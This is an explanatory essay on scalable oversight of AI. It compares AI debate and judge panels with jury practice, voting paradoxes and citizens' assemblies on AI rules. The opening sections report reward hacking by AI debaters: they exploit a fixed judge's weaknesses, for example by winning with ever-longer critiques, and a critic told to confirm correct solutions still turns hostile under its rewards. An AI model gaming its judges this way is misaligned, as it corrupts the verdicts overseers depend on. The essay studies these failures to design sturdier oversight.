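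Adding judges to a panel helps only if different tricks fool different judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, each reward was the average of eight verdicts from the same model, and the solver without an opponent still learned to exploit that model. Voudouris and colleagues (2026), whom Carro and colleagues cite, argue that a diverse jury would be harder to exploit. Carro and colleagues tested diverse panels but didn't train their debaters against those panels. Apparently no one has published a test of rotating judges during debate training.

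A developer could test for the problem without rotating judges by keeping a few out of training. If a debater wins 80% of its cases before the training judges but only 60% before the held-out judges, and accuracy hasn't improved, it has probably learned the training judges' weaknesses. It would be useful to include humans among the held-out judges, since tricks that work on one language model may work on others.

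Another option is to train the judge alongside the debaters, as Anthropic did in 2023 using questions with known answers. The results with images suggest that this can help, but the training needs reliable answers, and the judge may not improve on questions where nobody has them.

### Keeping evidence from the panel

Courts exclude some evidence because it is more likely to inflame jurors than inform them. The best-tested equivalent in AI debate is a word limit. In early runs of the Google DeepMind experiment, critics wrote longer and longer attacks until they won almost every case, because the judge favoured longer ones. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, though a critic may need more space to explain a subtle mistake.

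Controlling the format doesn't always help. When the researchers required a solver working without a critic to present its work in short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and fell quickly. They didn't test removing bold text, capital letters or comments written as if by the judge, which a program could do before a panel reads the argument. Having another AI model rewrite the argument in neutral language would remove more tricks, but it might also remove facts, as Wan and colleagues' agents did.

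### Cross-examination

There is little evidence so far that letting the judge ask questions improves accuracy. Elasky and colleagues found no significant effect in preliminary tests. They also found that removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one good critique provided most of the benefit. In Rahman and colleagues' study, people could question both debaters and single advisers, so the results can't show what effect the questions had.

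An advocate's opponent may be a better questioner than the judge. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes work at OpenAI in 2019 that included a form of cross-examination no court could use. A debater can question a copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate, before the opponent knew which answer would suit it later. If an AI system changes what it means by "safe" partway through its argument, the earlier copy's answers may reveal the change. None of the 2025 and 2026 experiments described here tested this.

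### A neutral expert

US federal judges can appoint their own expert, though they rarely do. A developer could likewise give a panel an AI adviser that has no side to defend, but would have to train it carefully. The Google DeepMind researchers told some critics to act as an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. Because training still rewarded critics for getting solutions rejected, they became just as hostile as critics told to attack.

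Two AI advisers could also work through their disagreements together instead of debating. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared the two approaches, using one pair of advisers and judges of different strengths. Collaboration raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3 percentage points on average, but lowered the accuracy of two stronger judges by 3.7 and 2.8 points. Weak judges may find an agreed explanation easier to check, while stronger ones can learn from the debate. Two advisers with the same blind spot could also agree on a mistake.

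Knowing the truth and persuading a judge of it are different skills. The Google DeepMind researchers used the answer key to train a critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do so accurately. But it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the fixed judge of the correct verdict. A panel that keeps rejecting sound explanations might do better to ask a neutral AI expert for its verdict and confidence level, and use the expert's record on cases with known answers to decide how much to trust both.

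## What can a panel do when its members disagree about the standard?

A neutral expert can tell a panel how often a chatbot's advice leads to harm, but not how much harm is acceptable in exchange for useful advice. Panel members may therefore agree with everything the expert says and still disagree about how to vote.

Three reviewers might have to decide whether a chatbot should have explained how to pick a lock. Each would estimate what share of the people who ask are burglars, then give the largest share they would tolerate.

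| Reviewer | Estimated share of burglars | Largest acceptable share | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 2% | Allow |
| Second | 5% | 10% | Allow |
| Third | 1% | 0.5% | Block |

The first and third reviewers agree about the facts, and the second thinks the answer is five times as risky as they do. Someone who saw only the votes might think the third reviewer had seen a danger that the others missed. Better evidence about burglars would settle the dispute between the first and third only if it moved their estimate below 0.5% or above 2%.

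A panel can find out which kind of disagreement it has by collecting the two numbers separately. Reviewers can rarely express a real judgment as one percentage, but they can usually say what evidence would change their vote. If no evidence would, the disagreement is probably about values.

### What jurors mean by "sure"

Courts try to prevent disagreement about values by giving every juror the same standard. In England and Wales, judges tell jurors to convict only if they are sure of the defendant's guilt. *Are you sure?* (McKeown, Keane and Stares, 2026) reported a survey on what people take "sure" to mean. According to New Law Journal's *How sure is 'sure' enough?* (2026), 76% thought jurors must be "absolutely certain", while 10% thought it was enough for guilt to be "probable". About half said that any doubt requires an acquittal. Only 5% correctly identified both how probable guilt must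 be and what kind of doubt counts.

Explaining the standard can make it less clear. Comparing it with the certainty people want before an important decision in their own lives confused them and risked weakening the standard. McKeown and colleagues also suggest telling jurors that the standard is the same however serious the offence.

People's answers also depend on how they are asked. In *On measuring quantitative interpretations of reasonable doubt*, Dhami (2008) compared three methods, including asking directly for a rating and calculating a threshold from decision theory. The results differed significantly and didn't correlate, so a person who looked strict on one measure could look lenient on another.

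The 76% figure therefore shouldn't be taken literally. Jurors who insisted on absolute certainty would almost never convict, yet juries in the four American courts of the hung-jury study convicted about 68% of defendants. But smaller differences in the standard can still split a jury. If all twelve jurors think guilt is 95% likely, those who require 90% will vote to convict and those who require 99% will vote to acquit. Rereading the testimony won't resolve their disagreement, because they already agree on how likely guilt is. The first group treats a wrongful conviction as nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and the second treats it as 99 times as bad.

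Zander (2026) wants an expert committee to advise whether courts could help jurors more (*Reasonable doubt?*). Mueller-Johnson, Dhami and Lundrigan (2017) cite earlier research which found that the wording of the judge's instructions can influence how people interpret the standard (*Effects of Judicial Instructions and Juror Characteristics on Interpretations of Beyond Reasonable Doubt*). A developer who tells reviewers to block an answer if they are "sure" it is harmful should expect the same problem but, unlike most courts, can state the required level of certainty as a number.

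### When jurors reject the law

Jurors may understand the standard and still refuse to apply it. In jury nullification, they acquit a defendant they believe is guilty under the law. *Nullification at Work?* (Hannaford-Agor and Hans, 2003) traces the practice back to a London trial of 1670. The jury acquitted William Penn and William Mead, who had been preaching in the street, and the court fined and imprisoned the jurors. One juror, Bushell, sued and won, which established that courts may not punish jurors for their verdicts.

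People still disagree about whether nullification is a safeguard or an abuse. The legal scholar Darryl Brown distinguishes four reasons for it: an unjust law, a fair law that would produce an unjust result, serious misconduct by the state, and prejudice. Of these, he considers only prejudice inconsistent with the rule of law. In 2002, 78% of voters in South Dakota rejected an amendment that would have let defendants argue to the jury that the law itself was wrong.

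Hannaford-Agor and Hans looked for nullification in 372 trials from the hung-jury study. They asked jurors to rate the fairness of the law and of the legally correct outcome on a scale from 1 to 7. They couldn't ask jurors whether they had ignored the law, partly because admitting it might have given someone grounds for an appeal.

| Average rating by jurors | Jury mostly convicted | Jury hung on a charge | Jury mostly acquitted |
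|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the law | 6.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Fairness of the legally correct outcome | 5.7 | 4.6 | 5.1 |

Clear cases of nullification were rare. Jurors rated the evidence as strongly favouring the prosecution in 53 trials, and only four of those ended mostly in acquittal. In two of the four, jurors also gave low ratings for fairness, but both had another possible explanation. Jurors in one didn't find the police evidence very believable, and the judge in the other thought the evidence favoured the defence. Concerns about fairness played some part in 12 of the 46 trials with hung juries and were the only apparent cause in three.

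In 30 trials, the judge rated the prosecution's evidence as strong, but the jury hung or mostly acquitted. In seven of these trials, jurors gave the law a low rating for fairness, and in all seven they also saw the evidence as more ambiguous than the judge did. Hannaford-Agor and Hans think jurors' sense of fairness probably affects how they interpret the evidence. If so, jurors who dislike a law may sincerely conclude that the defendant didn't break it.

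A reviewer on an oversight panel who thinks a ban on medical advice is too strict could easily decide that naming a dose isn't medical advice. The developer will see this as a disagreement about facts. One remedy is to ask reviewers separately what the rule requires and whether that is the right result. Reviewers can then object to a rule without distorting the facts, and the developer learns which rules need changing.

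### When there is no correct answer to find

The Condorcet jury theorem depends on each judge's chance of being right. That chance is well defined when the question is whether a program crashes, because anyone can run it and check. But if the question is whether a chatbot should write jokes about a religion, and the answer depends on the members' own values, there is nothing independent of those values for a member to be right about, so the theorem has no direct meaning. Defining the correct answer as whatever most members prefer doesn't solve this, because the majority would then always be right by definition, even on a panel of three people who had heard no evidence.

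A larger panel can still be more representative. If 60% of residents would allow the jokes after hearing the arguments, a random panel of nine will have a majority for allowing them 73% of the time. With 101 members, that rises to 98%. The jury theorem uses the same arithmetic to work out how often a majority is correct, but here the figures show only how often the panel matches the public. If the public would allow something cruel, a larger panel is also more likely than a smaller one to allow it.

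If moral questions have correct answers whatever anyone thinks, as some philosophers believe, Condorcet's jury theorem could in principle apply to them. But nobody has a list of correct answers to show that panel members are right more than half the time. If they are right less than half the time, adding members makes the majority verdict less likely to be correct.

### Three judges and two conditions

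A panel's majority votes can contradict each other even when every member accepts the same rule. Suppose a panel must decide whether an AI agent may delete a customer's old files, and the rule is to approve the deletion only if the customer authorised it and the possible loss is acceptable.

| Judge | Did the customer authorise it? | Is the possible loss acceptable? | Approve the deletion? |
|---|---|---|---|
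| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge has applied the rule correctly. Yet the majority believes that the deletion meets both conditions, and the majority rejects it.

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in courts where several judges sit together. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit showed in 2002 that it is much more general, and it is now often called the discursive dilemma. They proved that no voting method can do all of the following:

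- accept any consistent set of opinions that the judges might hold
- give every judge equal weight
- settle each question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question
- always produce a complete and consistent set of answers.

A panel must give up at least one of these. Most panels give up the third, in one of two ways. They can vote on each condition and apply the rule to the results, which would approve the deletion. Or they can vote directly on the outcome and ignore what the majority thinks about each condition, which would reject it.

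If both conditions have correct answers, a designer can compare the accuracy of the two methods. The table assumes nine judges who are each right 70% of the time about each condition, with independent errors. The last column shows a stricter version of voting on reasons.

| Conditions really met | Approved by majority votes on each condition | Approved by a majority vote on the action | Approved if each condition gets six votes |
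|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 81% | 48% | 53% |
| Only one | 9% | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| Neither | 1% | 0.05% | 0.06% |

Voting on the action is much stricter than it looks. A judge approves a deletion that meets both conditions only if they are right about both, which happens 49% of the time. Because this is below half, adding judges makes the panel reject even more of these deletions. A designer who wants a cautious panel would do better to require six votes on each condition, which approves more of the deletions that meet both conditions and fewer of those that meet only one.

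Voting on reasons, however, works only if the rule lists every condition that matters. It also gives judges an incentive to misreport their views, as a few people did in the laboratory experiments where preferences conflicted. For example, the second judge believes the customer authorised the deletion, but she can block it by voting that the customer did not.

The accuracy figures don't apply if whether the loss is acceptable is a question of values. Voting on reasons is still more useful to the people affected, because they can learn from a rejection what to fix. After a vote on the action alone, the AI agent's developer would learn only that the panel had rejected the deletion, even though, for each condition, most members thought the deletion met it.

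### Residents who write rules for AI

Unlike jurors, members of a citizens' assembly have to work out their own priorities. Companies have tried asking the public for AI rules. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals online. Anthropic then trained a model on the most widely supported principles, a method it called Collective Constitutional AI. The model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own principles and was about equally capable. Anthropic later added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to its own list.

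Those participants voted without meeting. The "Habermas Machine", which Google DeepMind researchers described in 2024, helps small groups look for agreement. A language model drafts a joint statement from the members' opinions and revises it after they criticise it. Members preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. But a statement that everybody can accept may be too vague to serve as a rule, and these groups had no authority to make rules.

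Snohomish County, near Seattle, went further in 2026 by holding an assembly on how its government should use AI. The organisers posted 15,000 letters and selected 40 residents by sortition. Thirty-two came on the first day and 29 took part in the final votes, according to *A New Way to Hear from the Public*. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that over three weekends the residents questioned experts, studied the county's existing AI tools, and acted out scenes such as a heart attack victim's emergency call to an AI operator that fails to detect the urgency. Each resident received $500.

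A recommendation needed at least 80% support in an anonymous vote. The assembly approved 35 of more than 50 proposals, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. The approved proposals include telling residents when they are dealing with an AI system and having humans make all final decisions. A proposal that the county use AI as a tool for employees, not to replace a whole department or type of job, failed with 79% support. If all 29 members voted, it got 23 votes and needed 24.

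The high threshold gives some protection against the discursive dilemma. With 29 voters, at most five can oppose any approved recommendation. Five approved recommendations can therefore have at most 25 opponents in total, so at least four members supported all five. As long as those members' own views are consistent, the five recommendations can't contradict one another. A simple majority can't guarantee this for even three linked statements, as the deletion example shows. The drawback of a high threshold is that an assembly may leave a question unanswered, as this one did on whether to replace whole departments.

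A high threshold also makes vague recommendations more likely to pass than precise ones. The one unanimous recommendation was that the county should use AI only if it judges AI to be "the best solution" after weighing matters such as the scale of the problem. Few people would vote against a standard that general. Members found it harder to agree on a maximum error rate. One group wanted the county to stop using any AI system with an error rate above 15%, while others thought the limit should be closer to 5%.

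Members also had limited control of the agenda. Jessica Rhodes, who works at a primary school, complained that the facilitators kept steering people away from the environmental effects of data centres. She and a few others wrote their own recommendations, which the organisers put in an appendix. Members heard from AI company leaders but never from the county staff who would have to follow the assembly's rules, because the county executive kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence. A lottery prevents organisers from hand-picking the members, but organisers still choose the question and the experts.

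The county council had agreed in advance to receive and respond to the recommendations (Mehr Demokratie, *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*). Assembly members presented their report on July 8, and the council recognised their work (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*). Council members told KNKX that they would consider turning the recommendations into law, but there appears to be no report that they had done so by early December.

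### A citizens' assembly for the world

Political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, want to use an assembly for a much larger decision, how fast to develop frontier AI. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said the most advanced AI development should proceed at a more careful pace. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) argue that the companies can't simply agree to slow down, because the American and Chinese governments each fear giving the other an advantage.

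They compare the choice between slowing down and racing to a stag hunt. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Every hunter would rather have the stag, but one who doubts the others will settle for a hare. In an invented example, a shared slowdown might be worth 4 to each of two countries, racing 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone 0. A country should then slow down if it thinks its rival is more than 75% likely to do the same. Trustworthy evidence about the rival could raise its estimate that far, without a world government to force either country.

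Landemore and Tang say this assurance requires verification and a witness that all sides believe. Outside evaluators could do the verification, but the companies hire them and set the risk thresholds they use. So Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of the companies and national governments.

The argument fails if either government values winning the race more than a shared slowdown, because racing would then be its best choice even if it trusted its rival completely. Both governments would also have to trust the lottery, the translators and whoever chose the experts. Members from some countries might not feel free to disagree with their own leaders.

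Tang ran a smaller version of this in 2024 as Taiwan's digital minister. The ministry texted 200,000 random phone numbers about scam advertisements made with AI. About 450 people then discussed the problem online, and within months parliament passed a law that included stricter rules for online advertising. Introducing an interview with Tang in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, Frazier (2026) notes that polls give only broad indications of how the public might evaluate different proposals. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants public deliberation to become central to international AI governance.

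The usual objection to such assemblies is that members know too little. Some members of the Snohomish County assembly arrived without knowing what a large language model was. By the end, council member Jared Mead thought they "probably know more about AI than any of the county council members". They may have learned enough to decide what the county should tell residents, but 40 hours of study won't teach anyone to judge whether a training run is dangerous.

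Speed is a harder problem. The Snohomish assembly took five weeks from its first meeting to its final vote, and the council received the report a month later. Taiwan's process was faster, but no assembly could meet every time a company wanted to release a model.

Governments can also ignore an assembly's recommendations. After France's citizens' convention on climate made 149 proposals in 2020, President Macron immediately rejected three, and the government later weakened many others. A promise to respond, like the one in Snohomish County, is more useful if it includes a deadline and a written reason for each rejection.

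### Setting the standard and applying it

An assembly's slowness and lack of expertise matter much less if it doesn't decide individual cases. It could meet every year or two to set the standard, and a smaller panel of people or AI judges could apply it every day. Courts already work in a similar way, since legislators write most criminal laws and juries apply them. The Snohomish assembly recommended a "human oversight board" of technical experts, community members and county employees. One member said the board should classify each AI system by risk and plan how to audit it.

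The division makes the smaller panel easier to test. An assembly could decide 100 sample cases when it writes its rules, and a developer could then measure how often each candidate judge agrees with the assembly. A correct verdict would now be the one the assembly's standard requires, so the Condorcet jury theorem would apply again. The panel could still apply a bad standard very accurately.

The error-rate proposal shows how precise a standard has to be. Suppose the assembly sets a limit of 15%, and an audit of 100 of a system's decisions finds 12 errors. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 20%. If the county must show that the rate is below 15%, at the usual 5% significance level, it can keep the system only if the audit finds eight errors or fewer. If the auditors must show that the rate is above 15%, they need to find at least 22. With 12 errors, the county can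 therefore keep the system only if the burden of proof is on the auditors. If the assembly doesn't say who has that burden, the panel has to decide, and its choice can matter as much as the choice between a 5% limit and a 15% limit.

### Vague words and new cases

An assembly that sets a standard such as "the best solution" leaves its hardest question to the panel. Suppose an AI translation service would save the county $200,000 a year but make more mistakes than human translators. Panel members could agree on both facts and still disagree about which option is best. They would then have to settle a dispute about values that the assembly only appeared to settle, although nobody chose them to represent the county's residents.

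If people on a panel agreed on the facts but kept splitting on the verdict, their disagreement would reveal the problem with the standard, whereas a panel of AI models might not show it. Nine models with similar training could all interpret "best" as "cheapest for an acceptable level of quality" and approve the service unanimously. The developer might conclude that the standard was clear, when the models' training had supplied the missing value judgment. To check, the developer could replace "best" with several more specific instructions and see which one produces the same verdicts. If the assembly would reject that instruction, the wording needs to change.

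Other cases are difficult because nobody anticipated them. The Snohomish assembly wants the county to tell residents when they are interacting with an AI-based communication system. A county employee might later speak to residents through software that translates her words and imitates her voice, so that they are talking to a person but hearing only machine-generated speech.

The panel could ask what the rule was for, but members may have supported it for different reasons. Some may have wanted to avoid conversations with robots, which would make a warning unnecessary here. Others may have wanted to know whenever a machine could garble a message, which would make a warning essential. Together, the two groups could give the rule 80% support even if neither reason had a majority. Recording the reasons with each rule would help the panel only when most members shared a reason.

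The panel would do better to make a temporary decision, say that the standard doesn't cover the case, and send the question back. A few former assembly members, chosen by lottery, could answer it without waiting for the next assembly. The assembly should decide in advance what happens in the meantime, for example that the county must give the warning until it has an answer. Otherwise, whoever benefits from delay has a reason to keep the question open.

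The panel shouldn't be the only body that decides which cases to send back, because it may think a rule is clear when it has only become used to its own interpretation. Former assembly members could also review a random sample of the cases the panel found easy. If they accept the panel's facts but often reach a different verdict, the panel has started to set the standard itself.
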